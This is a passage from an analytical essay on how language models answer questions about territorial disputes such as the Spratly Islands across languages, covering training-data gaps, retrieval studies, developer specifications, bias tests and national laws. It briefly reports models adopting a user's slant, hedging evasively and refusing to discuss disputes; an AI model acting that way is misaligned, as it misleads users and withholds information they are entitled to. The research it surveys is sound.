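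Majority training could work well for a question with one right answer, but it could fail the Hanoi historian badly. Suppose the model mentions the French colonial files when asked in Vietnamese but not in the other seven languages. Majority training would then treat the one informed answer as a mistake.

In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) rotate each language's internal representation of political ideas to line up with the English one, then adjust the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its training. They report less political lean in two small models, with little loss of fluency. The statements they use concern general ideology, such as economic freedom, rather than territory. If the gap is in the English corpus, lining up other languages with English could spread it.

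Waight and colleagues similarly argue that a company could remove the difference between languages in a commercial model by translating every question before the model answers it. The influence of state media would remain, and users would lose one way of noticing it.

Consistency between opposing sides may be a better target. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen on paired requests about American politics, such as one to criticize socialism and one to criticize capitalism. They found that a model rewarded only for even-handed wording learns to hedge, while one rewarded only for helpfulness learns to adopt the user's slant, so they used both kinds of reward. On the prompts about wording, they multiplied the score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so that an evasive answer scored low even if it was balanced.

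With about 500 prompts of each kind, the score for even-handed wording rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Similar pairs could be built from the Chinese and Vietnamese claims to the Spratlys, although nobody seems to have tried. This training would only teach the model to use the information it already has more fairly, without supplying evidence that was missing from the corpus.

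### What an experiment on scholarship would look like

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of non-English scholarship in a model's training data and then measured its answers about disputes. Such an experiment would not need much computing power. Waight and colleagues chose a model that fits on a single graphics processor, and they shifted its answers with 3.3 million tokens, equivalent to about 250 articles as long as the Hanoi historian's. Collecting that many readable articles might take more work than the training.

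A basic version needs four copies of one open multilingual model. Each copy would go through continued pretraining on articles about the South China Sea:

| | Articles in Vietnamese | Articles in English |
|---|---|---|
| Originally written in Vietnamese | A: originals | B: translations |
| Originally written in English | C: translations | D: originals |

Comparing only A with D would bring back the old problem, because both the language and the content would differ. With all four, the two effects come apart. If the letters stand for each copy's score on some measure, then

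effect of the scholarship = [(A − C) + (B − D)] ÷ 2

effect of the language = [(A − B) + (C − D)] ÷ 2

In a hypothetical example, 40% of answers for A mention evidence from the French colonial files, compared with 30% for B, 12% for C and 10% for D. On average, the scholarship then adds 24 percentage points and the language adds 6.

Two more copies of the model would be useful. One would train on Vietnamese articles about unrelated subjects, to check whether training on any Vietnamese text changes the answers. The other would train on Vietnamese news about the dispute. Comparing it with copy A would test whether findings about news also apply to scholarship, which is now mostly a guess.

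All the copies of the model should train on the same number of tokens. An article and its translation are rarely the same length, so the experimenters would have to add unrelated text in the same language to the shorter set. They should also match the articles by year, length and subject, using subject categories much narrower than "local politics".

It's harder to decide whether to match the Vietnamese and English articles by the side they support. If the Vietnamese articles mostly defend Vietnam's claim and the English ones don't, a shift towards Vietnam in the model's answers might reflect only that difference. It's probably worth running the experiment both ways, because matching would show what the evidence adds, and keeping the existing mix would show what a developer gets by adding the literature as it is, including work from official institutes.

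To get closer to commercial training, the experimenters could scatter the articles among ordinary text in several proportions. One might be 0.26% of the total, the share estimated earlier for a hypothetical language with 4% of the world's indexed articles. They would repeat each run several times in a different random order. They would test every copy before and after identical post-training, with retrieval switched off, and ask each question in English, Vietnamese and Chinese.

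These are the outcomes worth measuring:

- whether the model knows facts that appear in only one set of articles
- whether it gets settled points right, such as that the 2016 award left ownership of the islands open
- which side it favours, using pairs of opposite statements like those of Guey and colleagues, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out
- whose claims, evidence and place names appear in its free-text answers, as judged by people who know the dispute and don't know which copy wrote what
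- how often it refuses

Knowledge and position need separate scores because one could change without the other. If the Vietnamese articles added new facts to the model's answers but didn't change its position, the gap in scholarship would be depriving users of evidence without making the model partisan. If the model's position moved towards Hanoi's and its answers contained no new facts, the articles would have worked much like scripted news, and adding more of them would be a poor way to reduce bias.

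## What models retrieve and which papers they recommend

If the Hanoi historian's article is online, retrieval could make up for its absence from the training data without anyone training a new model.

But retrieval could also reproduce the gap in non-English scholarship. A search tool returns only what its index contains, so a research assistant that relied on Web of Science would search a collection that is about 96% English. One that searched the open web could find articles in the free journals that the big indexes omit, but those articles would compete with pages from newspapers, encyclopedias and foreign ministries for the first ten results, and the model might not use the ones that appeared there.

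Two studies tested retrieval on territorial disputes, one using Wikipedia and the other using state media. Neither used scholarly articles, so their findings apply to scholarship only by analogy.

### Territorial disputes with Wikipedia passages

In their study of retrieval, Li and colleagues gave models ten Wikipedia passages with each BorderLines question and varied which languages the search system could use. For the Spanish question about Ceuta, for example, the system might search only Spanish Wikipedia, only English Wikipedia, or Spanish, Arabic and English Wikipedia together.

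The table uses the BorderLines scores. Bias is zero if a model names the controlling country equally often in that country's language and in the other claimants' languages, and consistency is 100 if its answers agree in every language. The figures come from the study's full results, and some differ by a few points from the numbers in its text.

| Model | Measure | No passages | Question's language | English only | All relevant languages |
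|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bias | 14.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| | Consistency | 82.7 | 76.9 | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Bias | 21.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| | Consistency | 78.6 | 72.9 | 86.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bias | 25.4 | 24.5 | 4.6 | 13.0 |
| | Consistency | 70.6 | 70.9 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Command-R 35B | Bias | 31.2 | 12.9 | 15.8 | 6.1 |
| | Consistency | 66.4 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 83.6 |

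For all four models, searching all the relevant languages gave more consistent answers than searching only the question's language. It also lowered bias for three of them and barely changed it for GPT-4o-mini.

Passages in the question's language raised bias in the three smallest models Li and colleagues tested, which are not in the table. The bias of Command-R 7B, for instance, rose from 3.5 without passages to 45.8 with them. In the four larger models, such passages lowered bias, though sometimes only slightly. Li and colleagues later summarised these results as showing that retrieval in a single language amplifies bias, but that is true only of the three smallest models.

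Three of the four models answered most consistently when given only English passages. This is hardly surprising, since speakers of every language were then getting answers from the same encyclopedia. If English Wikipedia leaves out what Vietnamese historians have found, they all get the same incomplete answer.

The clearest evidence that the retrieved passages affect the models' answers comes from a test with mismatched languages. When the search system could use any relevant language except the question's, the bias reversed in five of the seven models. For Llama 3 8B, it went from 25.4 to −9.0, so the model named the controlling country less often in that country's own language than in the others.

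When asked who owns the Spratlys without being given any passages, GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "PRC" in Chinese. With English passages, most of them neutral, the Chinese answers also changed to "Vietnam". But when also asked for an explanation with citations, GPT-4o drew different conclusions from the same neutral English passage. Asked in Vietnamese, it wrote that Vietnam's claims are "well-established and recognized in its legal framework", while asked in Chinese, it pointed to China's claim that the islands belong to a city in Hainan province. A neutral source therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral answer, especially when the model has to name one owner.

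Most of the passages on Crimea supported Ukraine's position. GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia without them but switched to Ukraine when given them.

Wikipedia is a mild test of how systems handle conflicting sources because its editors in every language are supposed to write neutrally. It is also a limited test for Vietnamese, since the systems retrieved passages from 310 English articles and only seven Vietnamese ones.

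### Territorial disputes with state media

Li and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with their collection of state-media articles, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the search covered only outlets from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, it covered the outlets of all the claimants. The team ran both versions once with the outlets' English articles, aimed mainly at foreigners, and once with their articles in other languages, aimed mainly at domestic readers.

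Answers diverged most when the models retrieved one country's English articles for each question. Bias scores for Llama and Command-R then exceeded 100%, meaning they named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in the other claimants' languages. Retrieving a country's domestic articles had a smaller effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that English articles may move the answers more because the articles for foreigners are more one-sided, or because models adopt a view more readily when they read it in English. They didn't separate the two explanations. The supply of articles may matter too. Philippine state outlets, for example, have hardly any pages in languages other than English, so a search of their domestic articles would find little.

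The one-country version is deliberately extreme because it ties the government's viewpoint to the language of the question. That is fairly realistic for a language in which one state's outlets dominate the web, but not for Spanish or English. Searching all the claimants' outlets made every model's answers more consistent and less biased, with both kinds of article.

However, it also produced the lowest scores for factual accuracy. Compared with no retrieval, state-media articles lowered these scores in eight of 16 cases and raised them in two, while Wikipedia passages raised them in seven of eight. The result is less serious than it seems, because the reference answers also come from Wikipedia, so a model that reads Wikipedia is more likely to match them. A model that had read both sides' arguments might also have good reasons not to name the country in control.

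If scholarship works the same way, searching Chinese, Vietnamese and Philippine journals together would give more balanced answers than searching only the journals in the user's language, though nobody seems to have tested this. These two studies made the model pick a country, so they can't show whether it would mention a historian's evidence in an ordinary answer.

### Preferences for English and for the question's language

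Many search systems convert the question and each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The numbers depend on language as well as meaning, so a passage and its translation can get less similar numbers than they ideally would.

In the Wikipedia study, OpenAI's system was 1.29 times as likely to retrieve a passage in the question's language as one in another language, and the ratio for M3, an open-source system, was 1.64. OpenAI's system also retrieved about 1.7 times as many English passages as M3 did. When the question was in English, 94% of the retrieved passages were in English even though the search covered every claimant's language, so adding the other languages made almost no difference for English speakers. The high share of English passages may partly reflect how much more text English Wikipedia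 has.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures language preference by translating retrieved documents into the question's language and checking how their ranks change. Systems generally favoured documents in the question's language. The exception was English documents, which scored near the maximum and often higher than documents in the question's language.

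Favoring the user's language can be reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites studies in which users of multilingual search preferred results in the language of their query, and argues that when equally good passages exist in several languages, a system should rank the ones in the user's language first. I think that's right for most searches. But the Hanoi article has no English equivalent, so an English speaker who gets only English results misses its evidence.

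Even after a document is retrieved, its language affects whether a model cites it. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested this using everyday questions from a Reddit forum and English documents that answer them. They had a model write short reports with citations and kept 792 statements that the cited document clearly supported. For each statement, they translated the cited document, left the others in English, and checked whether six open-weight models would still cite the translated one.

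All six did worse when the document wasn't in English:

| Language of the cited document | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 74.8% | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Chinese | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Korean | 70.3% | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| Swahili | 54.7% | 74.0% | 67.3% |

Part of the drop could come from poor translation, since the documents were machine-translated and the models had to match them to English statements written from the originals. Still, a drop of about ten points in well-supported languages such as Chinese is large for documents with the same content. Ki and colleagues also found that models favoured documents in the question's language when it wasn't English, and that they often cited irrelevant English documents for English questions.

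The pattern was less regular for territorial disputes. Korean passages made up 55% of the passages GPT-4o received for Korean questions but only 29% of those it cited. For questions in traditional Chinese, passages in that language made up 34% of those it received and 45% of those it cited.

### Newer chatbots and search agents

Both territorial tests used models that are now old, and Li and colleagues leave newer ones to later work. Tests of newer systems cover other subjects, but they show which languages current chatbots retrieve sources in.

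*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were based on each day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Some concerned international politics, such as which city hosted peace talks between Russia and Ukraine, but these asked for facts rather than a view on a dispute.

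Nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. For Hindi questions, English Wikipedia received 3.1% of citations, more than any Hindi news outlet. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4%, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most prominent Russian-language outlet cited.

The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly and 89–91% of those in each of the other languages. On a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but chatbots answered from English maritime sources, which gave 10–12%. The test counted the BBC's figure as correct without establishing which source was right, so this example shows that English sources replaced a Hindi one but doesn't show that the answer was worse.

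English sources don't always lower accuracy. Scores in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English scores. Language also isn't the only reason a model misses the original article. Three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC in any language, probably because it restricts AI companies' crawlers, as Suzgun and colleagues point out.

Agents that run many searches in a row can choose a language for each search. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 200 puzzles that need evidence from at least two languages. In one puzzle, the agent has to identify a town from a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of the puzzles, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 33.8%.

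In 37.8% of the errors that the team could classify, the agent covered only some of the languages it needed. In another 32.3% it covered them all but didn't connect the evidence, and in 22.2% it switched to a wrong language. Only 5.8% of the errors came from staying in the question's language or falling back on English.

This is good evidence that AI search agents can search beyond English, but the puzzles force them to, because the English web doesn't contain the names they need. A search for the history of the Spratlys turns up plenty of English pages, so an agent may not try Vietnamese at all. An agent that does find foreign-language documents also has to cite them reliably. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) put English questions to four agents, varied the language of the evidence, and found that the agents cited foreign-language documents less reliably than English ones.

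A source in the user's language can still come from another country. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked search engines and four language models about 1,901 news events in nine countries and counted how many of the news outlets returned were domestic. For people searching from their own country in its language, 41.3% of the search engines' outlets were domestic. The share was lower for all four models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity's Sonar).

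These were again older models, and the comparison is slightly uneven because the team could see everything the other models retrieved but only the sources that GPT-4o-mini cited. Results for people searching in English or from the United States varied by model, so the fall in domestic news is fairly well established for local users but isn't a general rule.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system relied on the same outlets. They picked one outlet at random from each of two answers and calculated the probability *C* that the two would be the same. Then

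effective number of outlets = 1 ÷ C

If two randomly chosen sources come from the same outlet one time in a hundred, the system's effective number of outlets is 100, as if it used 100 outlets equally, however many it cites in total. For English questions about a single country, every language model had a lower effective number than the search engines. Results in the local languages were mixed, and Grok had a higher effective number than the search engines.

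Counting websites by country can also make local material look scarcer than it is. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found that only 2.5% of citations for questions in Twi, a language of Ghana, went to sites with a national web address. Including Twi pages on international sites raised the share to 37.6%. An audit of sources on the Spratlys would need to record each page's language, its publisher's country and whether it is scholarship, because none of these reliably indicates the others.

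### Recommended scholars and papers

AI tools for academic research usually work in two steps. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) describes how a bibliographic database supplies a list of candidate papers and a language model then picks or ranks the most relevant. The database therefore limits which languages the model can choose from. A random list of 50 papers from Web of Science would include about two that aren't in English. A list of the same length from OpenAlex would include about 16, going by the corrected language counts. Real searches aren't random, so their results could differ, and a preference for English in the ranking would lower both numbers.

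The model's own choices could narrow the list further. He's experiments concern author gender and use only English papers, but the paper also reviews work by Algaba and colleagues, who asked models to generate reference lists. The models strongly favoured recent, highly cited papers in prestigious journals. A Vietnamese faculty journal is unlikely to be highly cited or prestigious, so a model may leave out its papers even if their language has no effect on the selection.

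The most direct test of country bias in scholarly recommendations suggests the opposite. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four fields of computer science, such as machine learning. They repeated each request three times and compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and expert judgement.

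All three models named a slightly larger share of scholars from developing countries than the comparison lists did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tian and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained the models to reduce bias in favour of scholars from developed countries.

This result is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little from it about the historian in Hanoi. The comparison lists are based partly on citations, so a model that matches them reproduces the field's existing hierarchy. The team defined developed countries as those in the top band of the UN's Human Development Index, so China counts as developing. The result for developing countries may therefore depend heavily on China, whose computer scientists are already well known.

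The team also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, so a Vietnamese history article would almost certainly fail even if it existed. Even in these well-known fields, only 20% of Claude's recommendations and 15% of ChatGPT's counted as correct. The team had tried interdisciplinary subjects first, but dropped them because most of the recommended papers didn't exist.

Recommendations of universities show a much stronger tilt. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to advise 360 imaginary students of 40 nationalities. Depending on the model, 52–80% of the suggested universities were in the United States or Britain. This result is a reason not to assume that models' recommendations of academic work are always balanced between countries, although choosing a university differs from choosing a paper and these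 models were much smaller than ChatGPT or Claude.

None of these studies of recommendations concerns international politics. He's method could fill part of that gap with fairly little work. He kept each paper's title and abstract the same and changed only the authors' names. A researcher could take papers on the South China Sea, change only the stated language of the article or the country of the journal, and count how often a model still picks them.

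## What developers and governments require of models on contested questions

A developer can train a model to present a dispute in a particular way, whatever the model has learned or retrieved about it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing the behaviour they want, and some governments add their own requirements. Most of these rules concern a model's answers rather than its training data, so they bear on missing scholarship only indirectly. China's rules are the main exception because they cover both.

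### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. By default, Claude should be "unbiased and even-handed" on political topics. It should lean towards balanced information, avoid volunteering opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", it should try to represent several perspectives, but also be accurate and comprehensive.

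For the Spratlys, the constitution seems to mean that a model should state as fact what the 2016 tribunal decided and describe the rival claims to the islands without choosing between them. The preference for neutral terms is harder to apply, because the constitution doesn't explain how to choose between names such as "Spratly" and "Truong Sa".

In the passages on honesty, Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even when this conflicts with the position of a government body. It counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. If Claude answered every question about the South China Sea with the same list of claimants, it would break these rules whenever the question had a definite answer.

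In its paragraph on political topics, Anthropic asks Claude to seem fair to people "across the political spectrum", which fits an argument between American parties better than one between Vietnam and China. The paragraph doesn't mention territorial disputes or call for the same answer in every language. Anthropic acknowledges that what people consider appropriate varies between regions and that some tasks are legal in one country and illegal in another, but the paragraph doesn't explain what Claude should do when two countries' laws conflict.

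Balance is also only a default, and a business that builds a product on Claude can switch it off, for example to generate one-sided arguments for debate practice. A newspaper in Hanoi could presumably set up a Claude chatbot that argues for Vietnam's claim, as long as the chatbot didn't deceive readers with false information.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition gives every rule one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, 2025). Higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Users and developers can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction, but context alone can override a guideline. For instance, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

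OpenAI's Model Spec treats objectivity as a user-level rule, meaning a default that users can override. Under this rule, the model should describe the significant views on a contested subject fairly, giving each attention in proportion to its acceptance and factual support. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that a user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it.

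OpenAI doesn't apply this principle to languages in that explanation, but it seems clearly to imply that asking a question in Mandarin is not a request for the model to change sides. If so, the shift towards China's position that Guey and colleagues measured in GPT-5.3 is a failure to follow the Spec. Another rule supports this reading. The facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and translation is arguably a form of rephrasing.

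A separate rule, "No topic is off limits", states that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject "is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI illustrates it with a question about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and adds that China censors discussion of them. One of OpenAI's two examples of bad answers is a refusal on the ground that the subject is beyond the model's scope, much like DeepSeek's reply about the South China Sea. The other describes the square's monuments without mentioning the events of 1989.

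The Spec also deals with local law, more explicitly than Anthropic's paragraph on politics does. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour that it makes because of local laws, especially where human rights are at stake. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, adapting a model to a country must not override any rule above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

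This protection has two gaps. It makes an exception for legal compliance, and many of the pressures on answers about borders come from law. Also, "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline. Read literally, the protection would stop OpenAI from giving ChatGPT a patriotic slant in one country for commercial reasons, but wouldn't stop it from having ChatGPT avoid a subject there. A user-level rule against deliberately withholding important information might still prevent the worst cases.

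As with Claude, a business can give OpenAI's model a point of view without its customers necessarily knowing. OpenAI has promised only that it will never intentionally use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes intended behaviour up to three months ahead.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026. None of the listed changes concerns objectivity, but one clarifies how a model should handle false premises. That could matter for a question such as "Why did the tribunal give the Spratlys to the Philippines?", which falsely assumes that it did.

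Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter. They say the app should give several points of view on contested subjects unless the user requests a particular one. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear to have published anything comparable to the constitution or the Spec. For the two Chinese companies, government rules serve part of the same purpose.

### How Anthropic tested for political bias

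In late 2025 both American companies published tests of how well their models were following the written rules. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's came as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that approach the same subject from opposite political sides. One request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks range from formal essays to funny stories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded the answers on three questions:

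- Did both requests get equally deep, engaged and well-supported answers?
- Did the answers acknowledge the opposing view?
- Did the model refuse?

The main measure is even-handedness, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. The models differed more in how often they acknowledged opposing views, which Opus did in 46% of answers and Sonnet in 35%. Refusals were rare, with Llama 4 having the highest rate at 9%.

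The models were tested under somewhat different conditions. Claude had its usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included an explicit request to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic points out that such instructions can change the scores appreciably, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up. Gemini's score is more impressive because it was achieved without those instructions.

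Because a Claude model might favor Claude when grading it, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This matters for territorial disputes, where politely failing to answer one side's request is a likely form of bias.

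The test mainly covers American politics, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess the models in international contexts. It also evaluates only one answer per request, with no further exchanges, so it can't show whether a model gives way as a conversation goes on.

Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions for its even-handedness test, so a researcher could adapt the method to the Spratlys. Six governments have claims there, so each kind of request would require fifteen pairs of claimants. But two equally long, fluent and respectful essays would still get full marks for even-handedness if both left out the same Vietnamese archival evidence.

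### How OpenAI tested for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the slant of the question instead of asking for two opposing answers. It describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. In the immigration examples, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". The examples concern the border between the United States and Mexico, whose location is not disputed.

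GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each response for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate side more than another
- refusing without a valid reason

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

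OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in 200 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would allow bias in 2% of the political ones. The share about international disputes is presumably smaller still, so ChatGPT could handle them badly without much effect on the overall rate.

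The topics came from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues that matter in the United States. AiNews reports that 20.8% of them concerned government and institutions and 16.8% concerned culture and identity, followed by public services and the economy. Foreign policy is not among the main domains it lists.

OpenAI started with American English and reports that early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions, which it takes as a sign that the method works globally. This evidence is limited because models might show the same five faults much more often in Vietnamese than in English, and OpenAI gives no scores by language. The test also leaves out web search, although Li and colleagues found in experiments that the documents a chatbot finds can change its answer.

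Of the five faults OpenAI tests for, uneven coverage is closest to the problem of missing scholarship. But the grader, GPT-5, can detect a missing argument only if it has information about that argument. If its training data lacks the findings of a historian in Hanoi, it won't lower another model's score for omitting them.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that limits federal agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's example of such a dogma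 is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is a domestic American controversy.

The order forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended lean towards Beijing, picked up from Chinese training text, would probably not break that rule, but it might break the first principle if it led to factual errors. The order doesn't address who owns any island or require models to repeat American foreign policy.

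In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal purchasing policy, required agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and get enough documentation from the seller to judge whether a model complies. The basic package includes a description of the model, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about training and the results of bias tests. The guidance doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score, so a company could offer results like those above, which are almost entirely about American politics.

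Agencies may also make exceptions for national security systems, which military and intelligence analysts use. Those analysts probably ask more questions about the South China Sea than anyone else in the government.

The order doesn't bind companies that sell only to the public. But Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* says that changes companies make to satisfy the government will probably reach their ordinary products. That is plausible because training a separate model for federal customers is expensive.

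### China's rules for public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image, incites separatism or undermines national unity. The Measures also call for developers to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which could in principle favour including more scholarship in more languages.

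A 2024 technical document set numerical requirements for applying these principles, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely kept them. The document lists 31 risks, including separatism and damage to the national image. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

It also requires developers to test when their models refuse to answer. The developer needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer needs another 500 that the model should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system, history and geography, and the model can refuse no more than 5% of these. A Chinese company's chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers to many questions about China and can't simply refuse them all.

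This may help explain why Chinese models sometimes refuse to discuss the South China Sea and sometimes state the official position without qualification. This is a guess, because the companies don't publish their question sets.

China's rules on training data require developers to sample a source before collecting text from it, and bar them from using the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Regulators could well count articles that reject China's territorial claims as content that undermines national unity. A developer might then have to exclude an entire foreign law journal, including its articles on fishing quotas, because of a few special issues on the 2016 award. It isn't publicly known whether any company has excluded a journal this way. But the rule could create a gap in a Chinese model's knowledge of English-language scholarship, the reverse of the gap that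 affects the historian in Hanoi.

The Measures cover services and don't directly regulate a downloaded model that somebody runs in Manila. But a model that a company trained for the Chinese market will still behave in many of the same ways abroad unless someone retrains it.

### One border, two laws

Some countries regulate how people may depict their borders, and India's law is among the strictest. Under the Criminal Law (Amendment) Act of 1961, as Parliament later extended it, anyone who publishes a map of India that doesn't match the official maps of the Survey of India can go to prison for up to six months. Only the government can start such a case. The Act also sets a prison term of up to three years for questioning India's frontiers in a way likely to harm the country's safety or security.

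India's law on maps is hard to reconcile with China's. India governs Arunachal Pradesh, a state in the eastern Himalayas that China claims and calls Zangnan. China governs Aksai Chin, a high desert further west that India claims. Each country's official maps show both areas as its own. Chinese regulations require maps to show the border as the state draws it, and in 2019 customs officers in Qingdao destroyed nearly 30,000 maps, partly because they showed a different border.

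Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a map of the border, or for a short written explanation.

| Answer | In India | In mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Map with both areas in India | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Map with both areas in China | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Map that marks both areas as disputed | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Text that places Arunachal Pradesh in India | Lawful | Probably unlawful |
| Text that describes both claims and who governs what | Probably lawful | Uncertain |

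The map that many cartographers would consider neutral breaks the law in both countries. India enforced its law in 2011, when *The Economist* had to put stickers over a map in 28,000 copies because the map showed how India, Pakistan and China divide Kashmir in practice.

Written answers give developers more flexibility than maps, since a sentence can attribute a claim to a government without endorsing it. Governments still object to some written answers. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the country's internet rules after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. For maps, it is unsettled whether a chatbot that draws one for a single user has "published" it and, if so, whether the user or the company is the publisher.

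OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they can avoid the worst of this conflict. But they still face it elsewhere, since ChatGPT is available in both India and Pakistan, which each claim Kashmir on their official maps.

Online maps have dealt with such conflicts by showing different borders to users in different countries. Google Maps shows users in India a solid line around all of Kashmir and shows users elsewhere dotted lines that indicate a dispute. A chatbot could do the same, and OpenAI's exception for legal compliance seems to allow it. Its answers would then depend on the user's location as well as the language of the question. Two people asking in English, one in Delhi and one in London, could get different borders, and a researcher who ran every test from one office would miss the difference.

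## What balanced behaviour on geopolitics could mean

Anthropic and OpenAI both want balanced answers, but neither explains what balance would mean when six governments claim the same reefs. A developer could choose from at least five standards: give the same substance in every language, give each claimant equal space, weight views by the quality of their sources, follow international law, or adapt the answer to the user's country. Each leads to a different answer to "Who owns the Spratly Islands?"

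Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is not an option, because a moderate view is still a political position and taking no position favours the stronger side. In the Spratlys, that would be whichever claimant already has the runways and dredgers. But they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they compare eight ways to approximate it. It is therefore useful to ask what each standard gives up.

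### The same substance in every language

A model that follows this standard might give everybody the same short answer, translated:

Six governments claim some or all of the Spratly Islands, and five occupy parts of the group. No court has decided who owns the islands.

Fisher and colleagues call this uniform neutrality and write it as

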